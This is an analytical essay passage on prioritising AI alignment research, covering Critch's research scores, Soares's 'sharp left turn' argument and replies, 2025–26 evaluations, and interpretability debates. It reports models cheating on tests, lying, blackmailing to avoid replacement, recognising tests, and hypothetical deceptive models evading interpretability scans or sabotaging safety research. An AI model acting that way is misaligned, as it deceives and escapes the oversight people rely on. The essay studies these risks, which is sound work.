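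The other main influence on the scores is Critch's belief that the hardest dangers come from many AI systems and many people acting at once. About half his reason for writing was concern that alignment research usually deals with one person and one system. He sorted the ten areas by the simplest situation where each applies. The three areas that need no human average 2 for helpfulness, the four with one person and one AI average 4.75, and the three with many people average 7. Interpretability is the main exception. It needs only one person and one system, but Critch thought it might also help rival companies and countries trust one another enough to make treaties.

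Critch showed why numbers matter with a calculation about routine operations, such as a person delegating a task to an AI or one AI upgrading another. If such operations happen a million times and any of them could cause a catastrophe, each must be about 99.99994 per cent safe for people to be even 55 per cent sure that none does. The calculation treats the operations as independent and multiplies 0.9999994 by itself a million times, which gives about 0.55. A developer who tests a system a thousand times without an accident has not come close to showing that level of safety.

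Critch's case for computational social choice assumes that alignment research succeeds. Companies that can make powerful AI follow its user's wishes will be under pressure to sell it, so it will spread widely. Society will then become too complicated and fast for people to monitor, and they will need algorithms to keep the combined effects of all the other algorithms compatible with human wellbeing. He thought leaving the design of those algorithms to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people who had not worked on the question themselves could not check the answers.

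This is a coherent argument for a high score, but it depends on AI spreading gradually among many owners. If a single project pulled far ahead, aligning that one system would matter much more. Critch admitted he might be wrong about how AI would spread, and said he welcomed work on the single-project case.

### Governance demands

Critch also thought technical research could prevent extinction by helping to meet "governance demand," his term for social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society. People may demand, for example, that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. He wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next ten to thirty years and start publishing methods that could meet them.

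In Critch's terms, publishing such methods legitimises a demand because it shows that companies could comply. If a method is ten years of research away, a large company can say that the public is asking for the impossible. That is harder to say if the method is a year away, and harder still if a competitor already uses it. When a company fulfils a demand, it gives lawmakers evidence that they can reasonably require the same of others. Critch added that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even to support a good demand.

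This explains why fairness scores well above robustness on a scale meant to measure protection from extinction. Critch thought that work on fairness answers a demand people already make, and so helps establish that society can govern AI at all. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview that year, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he also warned people who worry about extinction not to get "irate" with those who worry about unfair lending. He said both groups were trying to get computer scientists to admit that their work could do harm.

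Three people who commented on Critch's post found weaknesses in this account. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that missing technology was holding regulation back. Medical companies have to document how they develop and test their products, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without new research, so Holtman ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. Critch's main comparison partly supports Holtman. Critch pointed out that drug companies need certification, safety protocols and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses, and these are mostly procedures. But an inspector who cannot understand an AI system may learn less from its records than one checking a heart monitor, which leaves some role for interpretability.

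Shah used the same account to defend areas near the bottom of the table. He expected most governance demands to require companies to give their AI some property that people can describe only loosely, such as fairness. Developers would first have to turn the description into a training signal (specification), then make sure the property holds in new situations (robustness). Shah thought that within a decade this work could ensure, for instance, that language systems almost never trick people into believing they are human. He counted four of the six papers on Critch's reading list for preference learning as clear examples of work on specification.

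Another commenter, William_S, suggested that Critch could defend the low helpfulness score for preference learning by saying that the area is essential but doesn't need volunteers, since companies might make the necessary progress for their own reasons. But that is a point about neglect, which Critch scores in separate columns. Shah's summary of the post gives companies' existing incentives as the main reason for the low helpfulness scores. If that is right, anyone who weighs helpfulness and neglect together counts the same fact against preference learning twice.

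Daniel Filan objected that the post seemed to treat demands for governance as good by default. Established companies sometimes capture their regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors, and people who know little about an activity may regulate it badly. He wanted researchers to legitimise only demands that deserve it. Critch agreed with that conclusion but still valued Europe's data protection law and early work on fairness, because they had at least started the process.

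### What a low score means

Critch said that his post was about research, not individuals. He had good and bad things to say about every area but was not prepared to publish such judgements about people. Still, a low score can include criticism of a field's habits, which someone who works in it might reasonably take personally. He gave robustness a 1 partly because its researchers seldom reflect on society at length, which he thought left the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of its technology. Human-robot interaction scored higher partly because the work makes researchers think about real people.

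Each score is a judgement of a typical contribution, and a particular researcher's work may be quite different. Critch praised Thomas Dietterich, who works on robustness, for trying to connect it with how reliable human organisations work. Critch also expected a researcher who cared about extinction to learn something even from the areas he scored lowest, and he gave agent foundations the highest score for educational value.

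Agent foundations also drew the clearest objection to scoring each area with a single number. In a later review of the post, a commenter called Raemon wrote that the table does not distinguish areas that do little for existential safety from areas that could both help and harm it. Raemon had been surprised by the 3 for agent foundations, which reflected both possible benefits and harms. Critch thought well-aimed work there could be extremely helpful, but that a deep understanding of decisions might also help advertisers control public opinion or help someone build a dangerous AI.

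Raemon's objection is right, and it affects the advice a reader should take from the table. Suppose one area could do 8 points of good and 5 of harm, while another could do 3 points of good and no harm. Both would score 3, but someone in the first area should choose projects carefully and think about who will use the results, whereas someone in the second may do better to leave. Critch's text gives the right advice for agent foundations, which is to apply its results to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability, but a reader who looked only at the table would miss it. A scale that starts at zero also cannot show that an area does more harm than good, although Critch's remarks about early release suggest that he thought this possible for some alignment work.

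The result also depends on how the areas are divided. Sammy Martin, who was researching how learning systems behave in repeated votes, pointed out that Critch's favourite kind of work on training many AI systems together was finding ways for them to cooperate. Martin asked whether doing this by designing better voting rules wasn't also computational social choice. The same project could then score 2 or 7 depending on its label. 80,000 Hours had warned that redefining problems creates this difficulty.

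### Neglect as a forecast

A forecast of neglect is useful because a student who starts a doctorate in 2020 will do most of their work after the 2020 figure is out of date. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect, which Critch did not do, gives a rough illustration of the difference. The 2020 products are 56 for accountability, 48 for interpretability and 35 for social choice. With the 2030 neglect figures, accountability gets 40 and social choice 28, but interpretability falls to 16, below even agent foundations at 21. A student who trusted these numbers might reasonably choose interpretability for a two-year project and social choice for a whole career.

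Critch forecast less neglect in 2030 than in 2020 for all ten areas, with the average falling from 4.6 to 2.8. Because his measure compares progress with need, he was predicting that the gap between them would narrow in every area. That is rather optimistic, given that he also expected the spread of powerful AI to raise deep and urgent new questions about how to run society. His standard also varied a little, since he raised the neglect scores for human-robot interaction by about a point because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move into it.

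The forecasts cover several more years, but the one for preference learning seems the most accurate so far. AI companies now routinely train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, using methods descended from a 2017 paper on Critch's reading list. This supports his view that industry would put effort into the area, but it does not show that neglect has fallen to zero, because a widely used method can still fall well short of what safety requires.

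Interpretability is harder to judge. Critch expected companies to invest in it because they would need to understand their own products. If neglect fell steadily from 6 to 2, it would have been about 4 in 2025. That year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still thought the work was urgent and called for much more of it. Critch and Amodei could both be right if the work had grown quickly but the need for it had grown too. For accountability and social choice, a count of papers or staff would measure only effort, and someone would still have to decide how much progress is enough.

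### How readers responded

The post was well received, including by people who disagreed with it. Moderators on the Alignment Forum, where Critch published it, featured it, and Raemon asked other senior researchers to write similar surveys. The researcher Adam Shimi called it amazing and said he would send it to a friend who was choosing a doctoral topic. An undergraduate planning a thesis on AI safety left a thank-you comment on the EA Forum copy. A former colleague of Critch's praised the post in *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) for clarifying terms that people in the field use in several senses.

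Christiano made the main criticism. Critch had listed only two ways alignment could help existential safety. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI across the world, or help someone build AI powerful enough to make the world safe, which Critch thought came close to taking over the world. Christiano offered a third way by restating the standard argument for alignment, that if developers can better control what AI systems are trying to do, those systems are less likely to pursue things nobody wants. He could not tell which step of this argument Critch rejected. Filan made a similar point and added that alignment might be necessary but not sufficient for existential safety.

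Christiano also asked why success with single systems would not carry over to society. Companies and governments could use aligned AI as they use employees, and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. He agreed that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wanted AI designed from the start to fit into society, with a structure that outsiders can see is fair and beneficial. He thought problems of this kind were more likely to cause an existential disaster than AI that disobeys its users.

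Kosoy said that choosing between research areas requires comparing progress in AI's abilities, in aligning one system with one user, and in aligning all systems with society. If single-user alignment will keep pace with AI's abilities anyway, researchers should work on alignment with society. If single-user alignment is very hard, and solving it would make alignment with society easy, they should work on single-user alignment. She said the choice also depends on how bad the world would be if a small group controlled well-aligned AI and abused its power. Kosoy was not convinced by Critch's priorities and asked for more detailed arguments on these points. His ten scores don't address them, because he scored each area separately and she was asking how progress in one area depends on progress in another.

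Critch wrote that he had shown almost no deference to other researchers' judgement, which some might find rude, and he apologised in advance to anyone who believed that preference learning reduces the risk of extinction, but nobody in the comments complained of being insulted. The word "subjective" may have helped, though people still used the scores as career advice, and critics were no less demanding. His detailed reasons probably did more to keep the discussion civil. Unlike Christiano in 2018, Critch published reasons for every score, so people who disagreed could say which reason they thought was wrong.

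The label also applied only to the numbers. To explain what troubled him, Christiano quoted a sentence from the text in which Critch called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety". He wanted to know why Critch thought the alternatives were so much more important, even before considering how neglected they were. He said he was not arguing for relying only on alignment.

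## Soares's claim that most research plans miss the hard part, 2022

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, published "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge". Critch had scored whole research areas, whereas Soares assessed about a dozen plans, most of them listed under the name of a researcher who favoured them. He concluded that most of the plans would not help with the problem he thought likeliest to kill everyone.

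He called this problem the "sharp left turn". It would come when an AI system became generally intelligent and its abilities began to work in areas far from anything in its training. Soares expected the good behaviour it had learned in training to carry over to those areas much less well than its abilities. His main comparison was with human evolution. Natural selection produced hunger, sexual desire and other drives because they usually led people to leave descendants. People later used science and technology to invent birth control. Most of their new abilities came from culture and textbooks rather than genetic changes, so natural selection had little chance to correct their aims as they grew more powerful. An AI might likewise gain much of its ability outside the training that its developers use to shape its aims.

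His reasoning can be put in six steps:

1. At some point, and probably suddenly, an AI's capabilities will generalise to areas far outside its training.
2. Its alignment will not generalise equally well, so aims that seemed right before the change are likely to fail after it.
3. An AI that capable, with aims nobody chose, would probably kill everyone.
4. Researchers must therefore learn to keep such a system directed at a goal of their choosing through the change.
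5. Most existing plans take this for granted or try to avoid the need for it.
6. The field should therefore put far more people to work on it.

This is an argument from a necessary condition. If people cannot survive without solving a problem, that problem outranks everything that is merely useful, because the useful work comes to nothing if the problem remains. Soares did not claim that solving it would be enough. He also claimed that the problem was neglected, and said he was writing to explain why he thought so.

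### What a necessary condition can and cannot rank

The probabilities multiply, as they did for the company's accounting agent. Suppose the chance of keeping an AI's aims intact through the turn is 0.02, and the chance that everything else then goes well is 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.01. Solving every other problem would raise that only to 0.02, while increasing the first chance to 0.12 would raise it to 0.06.

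But these figures alone do not determine where the next researcher should go. If a team could add 0.1 to the chance that everything else goes well, or only 0.001 to the chance of keeping the AI's aims intact, work on everything else would do four times as much good. An unmet necessary condition limits what other work can achieve, but advice about careers also depends on how tractable the problem is.

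Soares was less gloomy about this than his reputation suggests. He thought the problem was "normally hard" and attributed his pessimism to how few people were trying to solve it. He estimated that the research directions he liked best would take a century at their recent pace. But only three to six people were pursuing them, and he thought that if fifty were, one might find something that led to a solution to the whole problem. He would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches, even if he doubted each approach as much as the ones he knew.

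Simple arithmetic supports him. If each approach has a 1 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, four approaches have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one success, and a hundred have about 63 per cent. The calculation does not hold if all the approaches are likely to fail for the same reason, as Dung and Mai found for several alignment techniques. A shortage of time would be such a reason, and Soares's main forecast was that there would not be enough time to finish the research he could foresee.

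The fourth step has a further difficulty. Soares wrote that good enough global coordination would also be a way to win, so solving the technical problem is necessary only if coordination and every other way of avoiding it fail. He was pessimistic about all the ways he had seen, but the claim that solving it is necessary is only as secure as his judgement about each of them.

### Four plans, with his objections and the replies

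One of the plans was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano was working on at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. As Soares described it, developers would train a second system alongside the main AI to report what the main AI knows. They would then find out as soon as the main AI began to contemplate deception, and could train the tendency away.

Soares had two objections. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model slightly after each batch of training examples, in which case developers might have no quick way to apply a correction. Second, the AI's concepts might become unreadable. He imagined someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution, decoding their vision quite well, and then finding the tools useless once the animals started doing abstract mathematics. A reporter that could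 keep up would have to be so capable that developers would need to align it too.

Christiano answered that ARC regularly considered abilities that come from elsewhere. An AI might search internally for good plans, work out how to think better, or build new algorithms, or patterns of thought might compete within it until the most successful took over. He saw real problems in some of these cases, but none that fundamentally changed the task. For instance, an AI that was aligned so far would want to stay aligned as it improved its thinking, and could work on the new difficulties much as future people would. To handle unreadable concepts, ARC wanted to update the reporter at each small step of training, and he thought Soares was only saying that ELK might be impossible.

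Another researcher who worked on ELK objected to Soares's description of it, saying that the plan did not rely on asking an AI whether it was deceptive, because the AI might not know. The researcher added that ELK was not intended to deal with the sharp left turn. They expected a catastrophe even if capabilities grew smoothly, because the tasks that would make an AI powerful also tended to reward it for taking power away from people. Christiano partly disagreed, because he thought the turn would matter to ELK if a reporter trained on questions people can answer failed on questions they cannot.

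This reply shows a limit of Soares's form of argument. If researchers must solve both the reward problem and the generalisation problem, the fact that one is necessary doesn't make it a higher priority than the other. To rank his problem first, Soares would have to show that it was more neglected or that work on it would achieve more.

Soares was harsher about a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, which he discussed under Owen Cotton-Barratt's name. The idea was that truthful systems could tell people about their own plans to deceive. Soares replied that nobody knew how to make an AI keep any chosen goal through the turn, even one as simple as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He thought the proposal assumed a solution to this problem and then made the problem harder, because truth is much harder to define than diamond.

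The main contributor to the alignment appendix in the paper behind this proposal did not dispute the technical point. The paper had never offered truthfulness as a way around the central difficulties, and the team had written that they expected to meet many of them. They thought truthful AI might be good for society anyway, and might attract people who would not otherwise work on alignment. So Soares was right that the paper did not solve his problem, but it had not been an attempt to solve it.

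Soares thought much better of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspected that concepts have a common format, set by facts about the world and not by the mind that uses them. Someone who understood the format could perhaps read an alien mind's concepts and choose which of them it should pursue. Soares did not believe the central hypothesis and did not expect the work to succeed, but he praised it because success would solve a large part of the problem. He judged a plan first by whether it addressed the hard part of the problem, and second by how likely it was to succeed.

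Soares also wrote that Wentworth was now spending most of his time on a descriptive account of human values, and added a sad face to show his disappointment. Wentworth replied that he had mentioned this once in conversation. He said he was really studying how abstractions come to be represented in minds and machines, which looked to him like a much more ambitious version of interpretability. Soares had endorsed interpretability too, but complained that most of its researchers were not ambitious enough.

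Soares presented the political solutions through an imaginary Critch, who wanted the leading companies to agree not to race or cut corners on safety, and then wanted governments to regulate AI worldwide. Soares thought the chance of such an agreement was gone by late 2015. He also thought an alliance would need leaders who could tell a good technical plan from a bad one, and that somebody would still have to produce the good plan. He encouraged people to try for global regulation and prove him wrong, perhaps after practising on preparations for the next pandemic.

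This account of Critch's view leaves out most of his 2020 case for technical research that helps meet governance demands. A later commenter defended the political route and said that events since the post should shift some credit from Soares to Critch. The commenter still put Critch's chances of success below 50%.

### Whether the people assessed felt fairly treated

Soares tried harder than most critics to avoid giving offence. He began by saying that there was dignity in working on other real problems, that his imagined versions of researchers were not the real people, and that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals. He apologised to anyone he had misrepresented. He also rejected the idea that people who try and fail to solve a problem deserve more blame than those who never try, and called everyone on his list commendable.

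He repeated these warnings in his labels for the speakers. He introduced one speaker as "possibly-mischaracterized", summarised another's view "perhaps poorly", and called a third "a fairly straw version" of someone who thought like Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah. Near the end he said again that he considered the researchers virtuous.

He was less gentle about the work itself. He said several plans assumed the hard problem away, and that people who hoped to succeed by training an AI with a little cleverness were walking into razor blades. He thought the worst outcome for newcomers was to end up making AI more capable "with a thin veneer of alignment research". His disclaimers defended the researchers' characters but not their research, which is one reason such disclaimers often fail.

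Most replies were friendly, but several people said Soares had got their work wrong. Ngo agreed with a lot of the post but corrected a line in which his imaginary counterpart could not see why Soares was worried. Ngo said he was worried for the same reasons, but could not see why Soares was so confident. Shah said he would not have called Soares "characteristically overconfident", though he did think Soares was overconfident. Another commenter complained more sharply about a long habit of misrepresenting Eric Drexler, who had proposed dividing AI into many narrow services so that no single system would be dangerous.

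Soares had shown a few of the imaginary dialogues to the researchers they portrayed, but stopped because their feedback delayed publication and he had other posts waiting. One reader said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when the researchers' own words were available to quote. That is a fair standard, but quotation did not prevent misunderstanding in the one case where he used it. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who worked on extending an AI's goals to new situations, had asked him to print their actual words. He understood them to want image classifiers to ask people about ambiguous pictures. Armstrong replied that this was a minor part of their method that he had repeatedly tried to play down, and apologised for again failing to explain it.

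In his reply, Shah also agreed that his plans did little about a sharp left turn, and said this was deliberate. He thought the turn was unlikely, so he worked on the situations he did expect. He added that his reason for ignoring it was not that it would be hopeless. For someone with his beliefs, Soares's charge of missing the hard part only restates a disagreement about the first two steps of the argument.

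Ngo took a position between them. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent and thought more people should work on cases in which the problem is hard. Dai and Christiano had accepted in 2018 that staffing should be in proportion to risk, and under that rule a danger with a 20 per cent probability could justify many more than a handful of researchers. A reader who thinks Soares's premise is probably false can therefore still accept part of his conclusion.

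### Who was being vague

Christiano's main complaint was about method. He advised researchers to find the hardest difficulties they could describe concretely, try to solve those, and learn from the attempt. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition about the hard part that neither experience nor formal reasoning had tested. If the intuition was right, Soares's best chance of helping was to say exactly what would change inside the AI and why particular methods would then fail.

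Wentworth objected that describing a problem concretely may be the hard part. Researchers who work only on what they can already describe could spend years on plans that all share a defect they have sensed but not yet defined. He thought that once people have noticed the same kind of obstacle several times, they should try to define it and mostly ignore plans that do not address it.

Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of how an AI would fail, not being "formal". He saw no pattern of such examples behind the sharp left turn, because existing plans failed for simpler reasons that people could already explain. He compared the dispute to one about secure communication, in which a cryptographer improves a method of exchanging keys that attackers can exploit, and a sceptic objects that this misses the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. Wentworth said he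 basically accepted this reply.

Another commenter suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems while Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted concrete solutions, so each side found the other vague. Christiano disagreed, because he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about everything. He supposed they would say that he was concrete only about the parts that did not matter and had pushed the whole difficulty into the vague parts.

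Christiano made the stronger case in this exchange. Soares's description did not give other researchers enough detail to test a plan against it, and his evidence relied heavily on a debatable comparison with evolution. In another comment on Soares's post, Quintin Pope argued that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through their brains' systems of learning and reward, and that each person then acquired values from experience. Pope thought this second process was much more like training an AI, and it has happened billions of times while the human species evolved once. A person who grew up fond of dogs would probably not wipe them out after becoming very powerful. Someone replied that birth control is still a case of behaviour departing from what produced it. That is true, but Pope's point was about how much weight the case deserves, which he put at about 4 per cent of the total.

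### What models in 2025 and 2026 reveal about the premise

In an earlier post, Soares had written that if a language model learned to answer moral questions as well as it answered other questions, he would not take this as a sign that alignment was easy. He expected little further warning before the sharp left turn, and admitted that this was an inconvenient feature of his view. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could a superintelligence that arrived without such a turn, though that evidence would come too late to help.

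Good behaviour from current models therefore cannot refute Soares, but it should make an undecided person a little less confident that he is right. Suppose someone starts with Ngo's 20 per cent and thinks that models as well behaved as today's had a 70 per cent chance of appearing if Soares is right and a 90 per cent chance if he is wrong. Seeing such models should lower their 20 per cent to about 16.

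The most encouraging account comes from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had become nervous early in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and the resulting models cheated on programming tests and lied. Most of them would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about the danger, which he later said "didn't age well".

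Anthropic's main measure was an automated audit. One AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave, for instance by threatening it with shutdown, and a separate model judges the result. Leike reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. New training data and prompts had reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend across several measures but judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes of more capable models.

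This counts against a strong form of Soares's second step, under which alignment should already be falling far behind as capabilities grow. It is weaker evidence against a sudden change that has yet to occur. The measurements are also biased, because a company that finds misbehaviour keeps training until its tests no longer detect it, so scores can improve whether or not the cause is gone. Leike considered one version of this worry, that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. He concluded that recognising tests played a fairly minor part in the improvement, though he could not say whether this was true of other companies' models.

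Other evidence from the same period is less comforting. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) lists deception and emergent misalignment among the harms that became increasingly visible that year. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, pointed out that models which learn to cheat for reward during training can become misaligned far more broadly. Bad behaviour can also generalise, sometimes better than the good behaviour developers intended.

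Hubinger was on Soares's 2022 list. His plan then was to find a training method that produced systems both capable and aligned, since capability and alignment were hard to separate in modern AI. Soares replied that they might not stay together after the turn. In November 2025, Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explained why he was pleased with current models but still very worried about future ones. He thought developers had met only the easy versions of the problem, in which people can read what a model has done and recognise misbehaviour.

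He had put numbers on three dangers early in 2024, and he now reviewed them.

| How a model might become misaligned | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Cases so far have been easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and almost untested |

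To illustrate the last of these dangers, Hubinger imagined an AI trained to run a company. Money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so the training would reward the AI for seeking them. With enough training, the AI might develop lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals. Rewards based on results would no longer correct it, because it would already be producing the results people wanted.

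In this argument, trouble begins when people can no longer check an AI's work, or when developers train it heavily on long tasks. Either could happen gradually, so no sudden leap is required. Hubinger thus keeps part of Soares's necessary condition, that methods which work on today's models must also work where people cannot check, but drops the suddenness that critics found hardest to accept. He also gives a testable description of how the failure would happen, which Christiano had asked for in 2022. Researchers can build what Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes as toy environments for studying misalignment in real models, and see whether training on long tasks causes the failure.

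One reader of Hubinger's essay thought the danger was manageable because progress was smooth. Developers could use each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable successor, and could learn from failures as engineers do when a bridge falls. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But he said a misaligned model would not need to seize power itself, because it could sabotage safety research and align its successor to its own goals. He added that smooth progress was exponential, so the gap in ability between successive models would keep growing. Another commenter was far more pessimistic and thought current models were at most a millionth of the way to having humane values.

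Leike accepted that nobody yet knew how to align an AI whose work people could not understand. He and Hubinger disagree mostly about what that implies for researchers today. Leike wrote that their job was to produce a model as good as they were at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do the rest, rather than to align superintelligence directly. People could still read the work of a system at that level, and he expected one to emerge through small improvements to existing models. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

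Hubinger supported this plan too, but he wanted people to keep working on the hard parts. He thought automation would come gradually and might leave much of the work to humans when the hard problems arrived. Developers might also have to solve some of those problems before they could trust the automated researcher at all. People who had never worked on the problems could not judge its results, and they might run out of time if they started only at the end.

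His case for not waiting therefore rests partly on lead time, which is still needed despite Leike's evidence of recent progress. Leike reported little progress in 2025, despite much effort, on tasks where success is hard to define, and alignment research is one of those tasks. He thought researchers could work around this by measuring progress in other ways, or by having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. A commenter replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may share the same mistake. If they do, having the model repeat an experiment many times would make people more confident in the result without making it more likely to be right.

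## Amodei's call for urgent work on interpretability, 2025

In late 2025, Hubinger worried mainly about models whose work people could no longer check. Researchers would depend less on such checks if they could read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a rapid effort to make this possible. Soares had ranked problems by whether people must solve them to survive, while Amodei's case rests on comparing two dates.

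Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected them to be central to the economy and national security, and to act so independently that he found it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they worked. He also bet strongly that, if interpretability stayed on its current course, researchers would be able to use it to reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. On these figures, powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before anyone could reliably diagnose its problems.

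This gives a reason to start at once, even for someone who thinks other safety problems matter just as much. But it depends on both forecasts, because a deadline makes a problem urgent only if extra effort could change whether people meet it. If powerful AI takes until 2040, researchers will be ready without hurrying. If interpretability needs thirty years however much anyone spends on it, hurrying is futile and the money would do more good elsewhere.

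Amodei thought it could, partly because research had sped up. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or pick out millions of concepts inside it. He also thought partial success was worth having, since each advance would let people find more of a model's problems. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that is the standard he otherwise expected in five to ten years, research would have to go two to four times faster to reach it by the end of 2027. But it may be a lower standard, because a tool that finds most problems can still miss the worst one.

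### A medical scan for models

Amodei compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scan. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. Developers would likewise scan a model for a tendency to lie or seek power, retrain it, and scan it again. He did not think they could rely on the model's behaviour alone, because a deceptive model would behave well when questioned. He compared relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

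The scan is useful only while it stays independent of training. Amodei warned developers against training a model directly on the scan's results, since the model might learn to look healthy on the scan without being healthy. Even consulting the scan too often while adjusting the training would gradually make it less reliable, just as an exam becomes less reliable when a teacher bases lessons on its questions.

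Researchers began by looking for meaning in single neurons, the small units of calculation in a model. In models that process images, they found some neurons that detected wheels and passed their output to others that detected cars. Most neurons in language models turned out to mix many unrelated concepts, which lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A technique called a sparse autoencoder can separate part of this mixture into "features", combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent.

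They had also begun to trace how features act on one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Dallas feature triggers its Texas feature, and these lead it to answer "Austin."

Amodei admitted that there was still a gap between such discoveries and practical safety. His best evidence that people could close it was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but the exercise doesn't show that they needed the tools. One reader's understanding of the essay was that the tools had given no obvious advantage over other methods.

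### What Amodei asked for, and his own position

Amodei encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. As an incentive, he said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. He told academics that much of the work needs little computing power, and suggested that neuroscientists in particular consider it, because collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than collecting it from a brain.

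Amodei wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want them to require scans yet, because nobody could say what such a law should require. He also supported controls on exporting chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. By his dates, even a two-year delay would only move the arrival of powerful AI from 2027 to 2029, a year before the earliest date he gave for a reliable scan, so research would also have to speed up.

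Amodei also runs one of the companies that determine the deadline, which developers could postpone by building powerful models more slowly. He opened the essay by calling progress in AI inexorable and comparing it to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. In a footnote, he doubted that even companies in democratic countries could slow down, given how much money AI is worth.

Some readers objected that he had asserted this without arguing for it, and that the belief was very convenient for someone in his position. One called it propaganda. Another defended him, saying that many people hold the same view for their own reasons. A third pointed out that using a lead to work on safety amounts to a short, well-timed pause.

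Amodei's stake in the conclusion doesn't make his dates wrong, but it affects what people should infer from them. The gap between the dates is as good a reason to slow model development as to speed up the research, and someone who didn't run an AI company might have given more space to slowing down.

### Why Nanda doubted that a scan could be reliable

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a model by studying its internal parts. He had publicly praised Amodei's essay and wanted the research to continue, but on 4 May 2025 he published a post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that no current line of research, on interpretability or anything else, would produce highly reliable ways to test or monitor a superintelligent system. He tentatively defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per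 cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

One of Nanda's reasons was that the tools make errors. They miss features, people misinterpret the features the tools do find, and the explanations cover only some of a model's behaviour. A commenter said that no explanation they knew of accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda also thought models seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits. He guessed that an important ability like deception would be in the clean part, but he could not be sure.

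Researchers also lack a ground truth, meaning an independent record of what is happening inside a model. A doctor can check a new kind of scan against what a surgeon finds, but interpretability researchers have to use indirect tests, which more than one explanation may pass. Nanda later gave Wiblin the example of a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. But the old fact may still have been there, overridden by a much stronger one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. Similarly, developers who think they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model may only have suppressed it.

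Nanda thought it even harder to show that deception is absent, since a failure to find it may mean only that researchers looked in the wrong place. Suppose one model in five is deceptive, and a scan catches 80 per cent of the deceptive models and never flags an honest one. A model that passes has nearly a 5 per cent chance of being deceptive. If the scan catches only 30 per cent, the chance is about 15 per cent. Researchers can't tell how many deceptive models the scan misses without some independent way of knowing which models are deceptive.

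A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get round this by running only the part they understood. Nanda replied that pieces which each make sense might still combine in unexpected ways, but he mainly doubted that anyone could understand that much of a model.

His two further reasons were that most of the best results came from toy or outdated models, and that a clever model might learn to arrange its internal workings so that the tools could not read them. He was not very confident in his overall forecast, because scientific progress is hard to predict. He also said he could not reason well about what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

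### A set of imperfect defences

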